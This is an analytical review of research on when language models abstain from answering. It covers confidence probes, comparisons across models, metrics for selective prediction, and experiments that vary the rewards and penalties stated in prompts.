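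Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model makes two partly separate assessments of its answer, one while producing it and one afterwards, and that both affect whether it abstains. If they are right, a model acts partly on the confidence it states, which would help with the problem Wang and colleagues raised, that stated confidence may not be the confidence a model acts on.

The model may instead have only picked up the human habit of hedging about obscure prizes. It would then give low confidence ratings to questions about such prizes and also tend to skip those questions. Its stated confidence would predict abstention but hardly track correctness, as the experiment found. The ten numbers used to control for content are too coarse to rule this out.

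Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a common source of the two measures in Gemma's activations. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, on the activations just before Gemma gave its forced answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in scaled probability and 39% in stated confidence. Probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained neither.

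Even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both measures of confidence, the same internal state predicted which questions Gemma would later skip. This remaining signal scored 0.77 on the usual scale, and 0.75 after controls for difficulty, content and available knowledge. It was present before Gemma was offered the option to abstain. They leave open what the signal represents, which could be a part of confidence that both measures miss or something else about how Gemma handles the options. Until someone identifies it, the two measures only partly explain why Gemma abstains.

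### Differences between models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated Phases 1, 2 and 4 with a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma. In all three, higher confidence on forced trials was associated with less abstention, but the amount of abstention varied widely.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on forced trials | 63.7% | 55.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
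| Abstained in Phase 2 | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Selective accuracy in Phase 2 | 69.1% | 57.1% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Indifference point in Phase 2 | 77% | 38% | 74% | 68% |
| Scale in Phase 4 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Shift in Phase 4 | −97.6 | +1.0 | −8.5 | −52.3 |
| Policy temperature in Phase 4 | 31.0 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 29.3 |

The selective accuracies can be calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The supplement lists 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, but those values don't match its own counts. With the corrected figure, the option to abstain raised Gemma's accuracy by only 2 points. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 9 points, but it answered just 18% of the questions.

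DeepSeek's scale and shift in Phase 4 are close to ideal, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as essentially well calibrated. But its policy temperature is high. On average it switches from answering to abstaining at about the right threshold, but individual choices often go the wrong way. At 80% confidence, its fitted chance of abstaining rises from 13% at a threshold of 0% to only 65% at a threshold of 100%. Some of this randomness arises because the procedure sampled DeepSeek's replies instead of taking the most probable one.

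Prompt wording mattered as much as the choice of model. With the Phase 4 prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This choice favours a strong response to the threshold, so the result shows that Gemma can follow thresholds under suitable wording, not that it usually does. They did not use Gemma's confidence to select the prompt, so the link between confidence and abstention is less suspect.

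Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis. It abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2, and about 40 abstentions in 1,000 questions would have given them little to model. The finding therefore applies to models that abstain fairly often under this prompt, and four successes out of four don't show that language models in general use their confidence in this way.

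### How far the causal claim holds

The false warning in the Phase 2 prompt may have led a model to choose option 5 because it believed no option was correct, not because it doubted its own knowledge. Low confidence on a forced trial would predict either kind of choice, so the regression cannot distinguish them. Phase 3 used the same prompt, so its results have the same ambiguity.

Phase 4 did not include the warning, and confidence from forced trials still predicted abstention. This is the best evidence that the link does not depend on a belief about faulty questions. Phase 4 also shows that the threshold affects abstention, because Kumaran and colleagues varied it while keeping the questions the same. In that phase they measured confidence but did not vary it, so something else related to confidence could explain its apparent effect.

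The claim that confidence causes abstention therefore rests on Phase 3, which tested one model, using the misleading prompt and a vector that may partly encode the choice of option 5. It is reasonable to conclude that these models' choices to abstain depend on information closely related to their confidence. The steering result is consistent with confidence causing abstention, but steering could also have simply changed the model's tendency to abstain.

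### Newer models and models that reason

The experiment used only models older than the current frontier models and required them to answer immediately. Kumaran and colleagues designed it this way to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty that arises during reasoning. They leave open whether models that reason before answering control their choices in the same way, and whether steering would work when uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning instead of one decision.

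In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement on somewhat newer models. They asked the models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Like the forced trials of Phase 1, this keeps the answer and the self-assessment apart. They scored each model by how much more often it claimed to know the answers it got right than those it got wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68.

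These scores suggest that newer models have some useful ability to judge which questions they can answer, but abstaining on that basis could still lose many correct answers for a small gain in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported not knowing the answer to about 18% of the questions, yet got 82% of those right when asked directly. If it had abstained on all of them, its accuracy on the questions it answered would have risen only from 93% to 96%, and it would have lost nearly a sixth of its correct answers. Park and colleagues asked these three models to report on their knowledge and did not set a payoff for abstaining, so the figures don't show whether the models would have abstained if given the choice.

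## Scoring the choices against fixed policies

Any model that skips questions makes fewer errors, even if it skips them at random. To show that a model chooses well, an experimenter has to show that it skips a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right. Even then, the choices are worth making only if they score higher than a fixed policy such as answering everything.

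### The table of outcomes

The experimenter sorts the questions into a two-by-two table. The rows show whether the model answers correctly when it has to answer, and the columns show whether it answers when it is free to abstain. Wen and colleagues use a similar table but base the rows on labels fixed in advance, whereas here the rows have to come from the model's forced trials.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 637 of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. When it was free to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. If its answers did not change between the two runs, it would have got 337 of the skipped questions right (637 − 300) and 229 wrong (363 − 134).

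| | Answered | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be right | 300 | 337 | 637 |
| Would be wrong | 134 | 229 | 363 |
| Total | 434 | 566 | 1,000 |

GPT-4o answered 434 of the 1,000 questions, a coverage of 43.4%, and got 300 of those 434 right, a selective accuracy of 69.1%. It abstained on 337 of the 637 questions it would have got right (52.9%) and on 229 of the 363 it would have got wrong (63.1%).

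The gap between those two rates is 10.2 percentage points. It would be 0 for a model that abstained at random and 100 for one that skipped exactly the questions it would get wrong. GPT-4o's abstentions were therefore slightly selective, but most of them seem to reflect a general tendency to abstain.

### What the choices were worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. GPT-4o's own choices then earn 300 − 134λ points, while always answering earns 637 − 363λ and always abstaining earns 0. Its choices beat always answering when

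300 − 134λ > 637 − 363λ, so λ > 337/229 ≈ 1.47

and they beat always abstaining when

300 − 134λ > 0, so λ < 300/134 ≈ 2.24

The table shows the total points for three penalties. The last column is the average score of a model that gives the same answers but skips 566 questions at random.

| Penalty λ | Own choices | Always answer | Always abstain | Abstain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 274 | 0 | 119 |
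| 2 | 32 | −89 | 0 | −39 |
| 3 | −102 | −452 | 0 | −196 |

GPT-4o beats random abstention at every penalty, which shows that its choices carry some information. It beats both fixed policies only at a penalty of 2.

The two limits, penalties of 1.47 and 2.24, set indifference thresholds equal to GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it skipped (59.5%) and on those it answered (69.1%). For any model whose answers stay the same, abstaining selectively beats both fixed policies only when the threshold lies between the model's accuracies on these two groups. A random abstainer is equally accurate on both groups, so it can't beat the better fixed policy.

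GPT-4o's advantage over the better fixed policy is largest at a penalty of about 1.75, where always answering and always abstaining both earn 0. Its choices would earn 65 points there, or 10.2% of the 637 that perfect choices would earn. That is the same figure as the gap between its two abstention rates.

These scores do not measure how well GPT-4o can pursue a goal, because Kumaran and colleagues did not tell it any payoffs. The call for caution and the false warning in the free-trial prompt may have changed its answers as well as how often it abstained.

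GPT-4o's answers changed between the two runs. Its favourite of the four names was the same as on the forced trial in only 82.0% of free trials. The limits of 1.47 and 2.24 remain correct as comparisons of the two runs' total scores, but the split of the skipped questions into 337 and 229 is an estimate. An experimenter with the full data should match the two runs question by question instead of subtracting totals.

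### Separating better answers from better abstentions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, provide a way to do this. They follow each question from the original model's answer to the outcome after some method of abstention, and split the error rate among answered questions into three terms:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

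Here r₀ is the original error rate and *c* is the coverage. G_ans is the number of errors the method corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of skipped questions that the original model got wrong.

For GPT-4o, with unchanged answers, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 229/566, or 40.5%. Random abstention would give 36.3%, the overall error rate. The highest possible value at this coverage is 64.1%, because GPT-4o skipped 566 questions and had only 363 errors to avoid. G_dis therefore means little without the coverage and the original error rate.

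Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers with 1 point, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. They compared TruthRL with an outside rule that withheld the original model's least certain answers, at the same coverage. The rule measured certainty by semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. Across nine combinations of model and question set, the original model got 84.3% of the questions skipped after TruthRL training wrong, and 84.6% of those skipped by the outside rule.

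The trained models still made fewer errors, because training had produced a net 5 more correct answers per 100 questions answered. Someone who saw only the lower error rate could have concluded that training had taught the models better judgment about when to abstain.

### Why a single score misleads

The option to abstain improved two of GPT-4o's scores and worsened two others. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, and selective accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. But overall accuracy fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, and right answers minus wrong ones, which Wen and colleagues list as effective reliability, fell from 27.4% to 16.6%.

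The metrics disagree because each scores abstentions differently. As Zhang and colleagues explain, overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the overall error rate counts it as a right one, and the difference between right and wrong answers places it halfway between the two. Selective accuracy ignores abstentions, so a model can score 100% by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest.

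Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%, so a fair comparison requires equal coverage.

The same comparison can show how much of its own information a model uses. An outside rule could keep only the 434 forced-trial answers in which GPT-4o was most confident. If more than 69.1% of those were right, GPT-4o did not use all the information in its confidence when it made its own choices.

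### Scores built on a confidence ranking

When an experimenter has a confidence value for every answer, selective accuracy can be calculated at any coverage. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve averages it over all of them:

AUARC = ∫₀¹ A(r) dr

where A(r) is the accuracy on the remaining questions after discarding the fraction *r* with the lowest confidence. Some papers instead average the error rate over all coverages, in which case lower is better.

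This area depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the model's confidence ranks them. If the confidence is random, accuracy is the same at every coverage, so a model with accuracy *a* scores *a*. If the confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the model scores *a*(1 − ln *a*). A model that is right 90% of the time with random confidence therefore scores 0.90, higher than the 0.85 for a model that is right half the time but ranks its answers perfectly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Gu and Hopkins that proposes additional measures to separate the two.

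The area also doesn't measure whether the model would abstain, since the experimenter discards the answers, and it averages over coverages that may never be used. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore reports results at particular points on the curve. One test on school science questions compared two measures of confidence for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average token likelihood and the model's check of its own answers. Switching from likelihood to the check cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, and raised the coverage possible at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The improvement looks much larger by the second measure, so the point should be chosen to suit the intended use.

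### Consistency and regret

Policy consistency and normalised regret, both used by Wang and colleagues, compare the model's choices with its stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model answers when its stated confidence is at or above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Normalised regret also takes account of how far the confidence was from the threshold:

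regret = |stated confidence − threshold| if the choice was inconsistent, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and always answers. At a penalty of 5, the threshold for answering is 83%, so its consistency is 100%. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91% and its consistency drops to 0%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Its regret at the higher penalty is only about 0.009, because its stated confidence is just below the threshold. Consistency doesn't measure the size of a mistake, and average regret can be low even when small mistakes are frequent.

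Neither measure accounts for whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model states 95% confidence on every question, always answers and is right only 10% of the time, it has perfect consistency and zero regret at a penalty of 10, even though it loses an average of 8.9 points per question. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest regret on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties but scored far worse than if it had never answered.

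An experimenter should therefore report the actual score beside both measures. As a further check, they can group the questions by stated confidence, find the share correct in each group on forced trials, and recalculate regret from those shares. This version of regret does penalise a model for acting on false confidence.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The gap between the two abstention rates can shrink just because a model becomes more cautious. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one response. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and criterion, *c*:

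d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For abstention, *H* can be the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and *F* the share it answers among those it would get wrong. GPT-4o has *H* = 47.1% and *F* = 36.9%, which gives a sensitivity d′ of 0.26 and a criterion *c* of 0.20 (this *c* is unrelated to coverage). Zero sensitivity would mean that the model could not tell the two kinds of question apart, and a positive criterion means that it leans towards abstaining.

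Suppose a model has a d′ of 1. With a criterion of 0, it answers 69% of the questions it would get right and 31% of those it would get wrong, a gap of 38 points. If its criterion rises to 1.5, those shares fall to 16% and 2% and the gap shrinks to 14 points, though the model is no worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

This separation depends on the model's evidence following two bell curves of equal width. The formulas also fail for a model that always or never answers, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%.

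Servajean and Servajean apply the formulas to the answers themselves, in tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. *H* is then the share of positive sentences the model labels positive, and *F* is the share of negative sentences it labels positive. The criterion shows which answer the model favours, so an experimenter can test whether the criterion shifts when one kind of mistake becomes more serious.

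### Meta-d′

A model's confidence ratings may separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than another model's only because its task is easier, since clearer evidence also gives more information about which answers are mistakes. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives a ratio that shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect. A ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it. If a model has a d′ of 2 on the task and a meta-d′ of 1.3, the ratio is 0.65.

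The standard method requires a task with two possible answers, an answer on every trial, and evidence that varies along one dimension and follows two bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o's four-option questions do not fit it directly, and open questions fit even less well. A test that lets the model bet on an answer it has already given fits better, because the bet can serve as a two-level confidence rating.

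The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information between answering and rating its confidence, for example by reasoning further. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work that challenges the long-held view that the ratio is independent of task performance and of general over- or underconfidence, and they mention an alternative that does not rely on the bell-curve model. Even a valid ratio does not measure calibration or show whether the model would abstain when its confidence was low.

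### What to report

A report of an abstention experiment should include the table of outcomes, the exact prompts and the following checks.

- Baselines. At each penalty, give the scores for always answering, always abstaining and abstaining at random with the model's own coverage. A model that never answers has no selective accuracy at all, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, so leave that entry blank instead of recording 0% or 100%.
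- Confidence intervals. If we treat GPT-4o's table as exact, the 95% interval for the 10.2-point gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. The interval for its selective accuracy puts the upper limit on the penalty anywhere from 1.8 to 2.8. When the same questions appear under several thresholds, resample whole questions, because 11,000 trials on 1,000 questions are not 11,000 independent observations. With very large samples, also decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. Servajean and Servajean used 0.1 for d′ and the criterion.
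- Repeated prompts. Test several wordings chosen in advance and show the spread of results. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 20 paraphrases of one instruction with a threshold of 100%, only 13 produced abstention rates above 80%. An interval based on one prompt leaves out this variation.
- Unreadable replies. State how many there were and count them separately. If 40 of GPT-4o's 566 abstentions had really been garbled answers, counting them as errors would lower its selective accuracy from 69.1% to 63.3%, and the whole gain would disappear. The experimenter also needs a rule for replies that decline and then offer a guess. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to extract the decision before another step graded the answer, and people should check a sample of such extractions.
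- Pooling. Add up the errors and the answered questions before dividing. If a model makes 5 errors in 10 answers on one set and 9 in 90 on another, its pooled error rate is 14%, while the average of the two percentages is 30%.

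## Testing whether models respond to the size of rewards and penalties

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least 50% confident if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at least 90% confident if it loses 9. Three experiments published in 2025 and 2026 changed the points in the prompt, and models mostly did not adjust in this way. However, GPT-4o did abstain more often when Kumaran and colleagues raised the confidence threshold in its instructions.

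### Raising the penalty a thousandfold

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, the experiment that compared models' choices with their stated confidence. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which moved the indifference threshold from 9% to 99%. They used all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. The prompt gave each of the ten models the question and the scoring rule but not the threshold. The model then either gave an answer with its confidence or replied "ABSTAIN".

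Abstention, stated confidence and accuracy barely changed as the penalty rose. With only 128 questions, a change of three percentage points is about four questions, so the result is stronger evidence against a large response than against a small one.

The published scores show how often the models kept answering wrongly. Wang and colleagues divided each average score by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, which makes it equal to

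share answered / (1 + λ) − share of all questions answered wrongly

The first term can't be negative, so a score of −0.5 means the model answered at least half of all questions wrongly. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, the best score was −0.517 (Gemini 3 Flash) and the worst was −0.862 (Gemma 3n). The best model therefore gave wrong answers to at least 51.7% of the questions, when it could have scored 0 by never answering.

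The table shows six of the models on GPQA Diamond at the same penalties. The third column gives each model's policy consistency.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices matching it | Score from own choices | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 67.5% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.9% | 16.0% | −0.181 | +0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.2% | 24.1% | −0.178 | −0.001 |
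| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 82.6% | 16.0% | −0.107 | +0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 42.0% | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| Gemma 3n | 80.0% | 28.5% | −0.590 | −0.152 |

GPT-5 nano is the extreme case. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5 nano almost never stated confidence that high, yet it answered nearly every question.

Applying the threshold from outside raised all ten models' scores on both of the harder question sets. Most of the gain came from abstaining, since no model ended up more than 0.007 above the score for always abstaining. Little further gain was possible, because a perfect model would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100 on this scale. On GSM8K, where the models got most questions right, nine of the ten already scored above zero without the outside rule. The rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score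 there, because its stated confidence averaged only 81% on questions it nearly always got right.

The share of choices that match the models' stated confidence drops sharply once the penalty reaches 10. Wang and colleagues describe this as instability at high penalties, but the flat abstention rates they report suggest a simpler explanation. The models kept answering as before, while the confidence needed to justify answering rose above the level they usually state.

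The prompt may have encouraged models to answer, because it told them to "provide your best answer in your own words" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues tried a second version, which told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. Abstention barely changed, but models still had to work out how much confidence was enough.

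### High risk, low risk and separate steps

A year earlier, Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. In one condition, the model just answered. In another, the prompt stated the points, allowed the model to refuse and told it to score as high as possible. The scores below are averages over the six models and three wordings of each prompt. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and a model that always refused would score 0.

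| Questions | Correct / wrong | Points not mentioned | Points stated | Steps in one prompt | Steps in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +1 / −8 | −0.619 | −0.573 | −0.600 | −0.162 |
| MMLU | +1 / −8 | −0.412 | −0.361 | −0.389 | +0.012 |
| GPQA | +1 / −8 | −3.661 | −3.471 | −3.434 | −1.312 |
| MedQA | +8 / −1 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.762 |
| MMLU | +8 / −1 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
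| GPQA | +8 / −1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.364 |

Under +1/−8 scoring, where a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses eight, a model should answer only when it is at least 89% confident. Telling models the points raised the average score on GPQA by 0.19, but refusing 5% of the questions at random would have raised it by the same amount. Wu and colleagues say that the improvement at high risk was consistent across models and question sets, although scores fell slightly in two of the 36 comparisons, for GPT-4o on MMLU under +1/−4 and likewise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MedQA.

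When a correct answer earned 8 or 4 points and a wrong answer lost 1, a model should have answered every question. The models still refused some, so telling them the point values slightly lowered their scores.

These models had declined nearly every pure gamble when declining was the only sensible choice. Wu and colleagues infer that the models can weigh expected values, but often fail to when they must also answer a question and judge their own confidence. To test this, they split the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the probability that the answer is right, and decide whether to give it. Putting the steps in one prompt made no consistent difference. Giving each step its own prompt, and passing its output to the next, raised the scores at high risk considerably. Under +1/−4, the averages rose to 0.224 on MedQA and 0.319 on MMLU.

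Some of this gain came from refusing more often in general. The average on GPQA was still −1.312, far below the 0 that a model would get by refusing every question, and scores at low risk fell. On MedQA, separate prompts raised GPT-4o's score under +1/−8 from 0.159 to 0.475, more than it could have earned by always answering (about 0.15) or always refusing (0).

GPT-4o's results on GPQA suggest that separate prompts also made it respond to the size of the penalty. It scored −0.054 at a penalty of 8, probably because it refused most questions, but −1.115 at a penalty of 4, hardly better than if it had answered every question. Most of its confidence estimates may have been between 80% and 89%, the thresholds for penalties of 4 and 8. If so, it followed the rule in both cases and lost points at the lower penalty because its estimates were much too high.

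The models did not always calculate an expected value, even when they had stated a confidence. In one sampled output, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points and chose to answer. In another, with the same confidence and points, a model concluded that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. Wu and colleagues argue that separate prompts lead models to do the calculation. But separate prompts also hide the option to refuse while the model is answering and make it state a probability before it decides, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. According to the paper, reasoning models needed separate prompts too.

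### Changing one payoff at a time

Zong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that GPT-5 mini responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the other two payoffs. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. The model could answer and state its confidence, or say "I don't know" and then give a best guess that did not affect its points. The payoffs started at +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and the researchers multiplied them by 100 one at a time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares they published.

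| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Answered | Wrong among answered | Average points | Better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 67.9% | 41.0% | 0.25 | 0.40 (never answer) |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 74.2% | 43.8% | 41.5 | 43.7 (always answer) |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 68.4% | 41.6% | −27.9 | 0.40 (never answer) |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Above 100% | 42.8% | 28.3% | 23.1 | 40 (never answer) |

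When the penalty rose to 100, the model answered slightly more questions than before, although it should have answered almost none. It lost an average of 28 points per question.

In the last row, "I don't know" earns 39 points more than a correct answer, so answering is a mistake at any level of confidence. GPT-5 mini still answered 42.8% of the questions, and scored about 17 points less per question than if it had always abstained. This was its largest response to any of the three changes, but it was still far from the best strategy of never answering.

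The prompt may partly explain why the model kept answering. It told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, so saying this about a familiar fact would be a lie. A model that puts honesty above points would keep answering the questions it thinks it can answer. The answers it gave were right 72% of the time. But honesty can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour. The models that Wu and colleagues tested still answered most GPQA questions when answering could only lose points, even though they could refuse by giving the letter N, which makes no claim about what a model knows.

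When analyzed with signal detection theory, the published shares give GPT-5 mini a sensitivity between 1.2 and 1.4 in all four rows of the table. Its criterion was −0.64 with the original payoffs, −0.89 with the large reward for a correct answer, −0.68 with the large penalty and +0.15 with the large reward for abstaining. The large reward for abstaining therefore made the model more inclined to abstain but no better at choosing which questions to skip.

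### The mention of a reward and its size

Changing the reward for abstaining within an ordinary range had much less effect. A later version of the paper gives the share of questions that GPT-5 mini and the older GPT-4o mini answered under eight sets of payoffs, all of which gave 1 point for a correct answer.

| Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | GPT-5 mini answered | GPT-4o mini answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
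| 0 | +0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 61.3% |
| 0 | +0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| 0 | +0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 0 | +0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| −1 | +0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 mini's coverage fell by 12 points from the lowest threshold to the highest, while GPT-4o mini's did not change. Much of GPT-5 mini's response was to the presence of a penalty. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, which appear twice in the table, its coverage was about 5 points lower when the scoring included a penalty, which looks like a framing effect.

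Mentioning a reward for abstaining also affected how often GPT-5 mini answered more than the size of the reward did. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers and no mention of points for "I don't know", the model answered 84.8% of the questions. A reward of 0.2 points lowered this by 16 percentage points, although it raises the confidence threshold for answering only from 50% to 60%. Increasing the reward to 0.8 points, which raises the threshold to 90%, lowered the share answered by only another 4 percentage points.

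Even the 4-point difference may mean little. Zong and colleagues also multiplied all three payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the threshold at 70%. Coverage should have stayed at 68.9%, but it was 64.0%, 67.8% and 66.5%. Scaling the payoffs therefore changed GPT-5 mini's coverage about as much as raising the threshold from 60% to 90% did. They call the model reasonably robust to scaling, which is fair, but this variation makes the small differences in the table harder to interpret. The 25-point drop at a reward of 40 is far larger than this variation.

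### Requests and principles that outweigh the payoffs

Other parts of the prompt had larger effects than most changes in the payoffs. Zong and colleagues added five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, to the +1/−1/+0.4 prompt. Coverage fell from 67.9% to 55.3%, although none of the principles concerned points.

Removing the request for a confidence rating had an even stronger effect. With the same payoffs and no principles, GPT-5 mini answered only 29.8% of the questions. Zong and colleagues consider this excessively risk-averse, because the model skipped nearly half of the questions it had answered correctly when asked to rate its confidence. But this version did best under the stated payoffs.

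| Prompt | Answered | Wrong among answered | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and confidence rating | 67.9% | 41.0% | 0.25 |
| Payoffs, confidence rating and principles | 55.3% | 34.2% | 0.35 |
| Payoffs only | 29.8% | 24.3% | 0.43 |

Never answering would have earned 0.40 points per question. Only the version without a confidence rating scored higher, because it was the only one in which the model got more than 70% of its answers right.

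The pattern was similar on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions. GPT-5 mini answered 15.7% of the questions when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know" without mentioning points or confidence. Under the full prompt, which included payoffs, principles and a confidence rating, it answered 73.6%, and 87.1% of those answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model from March 2026, answered 82.6% under the full prompt, and 69.9% of those answers were wrong. By these figures, GPT-5 mini averaged −0.44 points per question and the Google model averaged −0.26, while never answering would have earned 0.40.

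It is not clear why asking for a confidence rating makes a model answer more. The rating may give the model a way to express doubt without abstaining. The response format may also favour answering, since a model that says "I don't know" must still give a best guess. RiskEval also asked for a confidence rating, which may be one reason the models it tested abstained so rarely.

### Why a stated threshold has more effect

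Several factors could explain why payoffs in the prompt had much less effect than the threshold in GPT-4o's instructions, and the experiments rule out some of them as complete explanations.

Differences between models can't fully explain this. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and stating the points raised its score on GPQA under +1/−8 only from −3.336 to −3.210. The two experiments used different questions and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison is not exact. Models do differ in how often they abstain, and GPT-5 mini responded to the presence of a penalty while GPT-4o mini hardly did.

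The arithmetic is a more plausible obstacle. A model given a threshold of 90% only has to compare it with its confidence, whereas a model told that each error loses 9 points must first calculate the threshold. The gains from separate prompts fit this explanation. But models also failed where no calculation was needed, as when a correct answer earned nothing, or when "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1. Moon's experiment with small open models also showed that having the threshold isn't always enough.

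Overconfidence explains some of the losses, but it doesn't explain why abstention stayed flat. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence was far below the threshold and it answered anyway. GPT-5 mini answered PopQA questions across much of the confidence range, without the sharp cut-off at 70% that its payoffs called for. (Either model could still have acted on a higher confidence than it stated.)

GPT-4o mini's results are harder to interpret. Most of its answers to PopQA came with a stated confidence of 90% to 100%, while its best guesses after "I don't know" clustered around 30% and 50%. Few of its estimates lay between 60% and 90%, so a model following them would answer about the same number of questions at any threshold in that range, as GPT-4o mini did. But the estimates don't explain its behavior at a threshold of 20%, where it should also have answered the questions on which it was 30% or 50%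 confident but still answered only 61.3%. The low ratings are doubtful evidence, since the model gave them after answering "I don't know".

A lack of reasoning does not seem to explain why models fail to adjust to the size of rewards and penalties. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored higher on both of the harder question sets at high penalties, but its choices matched its stated confidence less often, falling from 18% to 12% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam and from 24% to 16% on GPQA. Wu and colleagues' prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer. By contrast, in the experiment with instructed thresholds, GPT-4o responded to the threshold even though it had to reply immediately.

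The remaining explanation is wording, which clearly matters, but the prompts' wording differs in several ways. "Choose option 5 if your confidence is below 80%" tells the model what to do, while "a wrong answer loses 4 points" requires the model to work that out. Models may be better at following instructions than at pursuing points. The difference remains even when the prompt states the goal, since Wu and colleagues told models to score as high as possible. The threshold prompt also had GPT-4o estimate its confidence privately, whereas RiskEval and most of the PopQA prompts required a written rating.

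Telling a model how answers are scored can change its behaviour a great deal. GPT-5 mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, but its behaviour hardly changed when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100. Models may therefore respond to being told whether errors are penalised, but much less to the size of the penalty.

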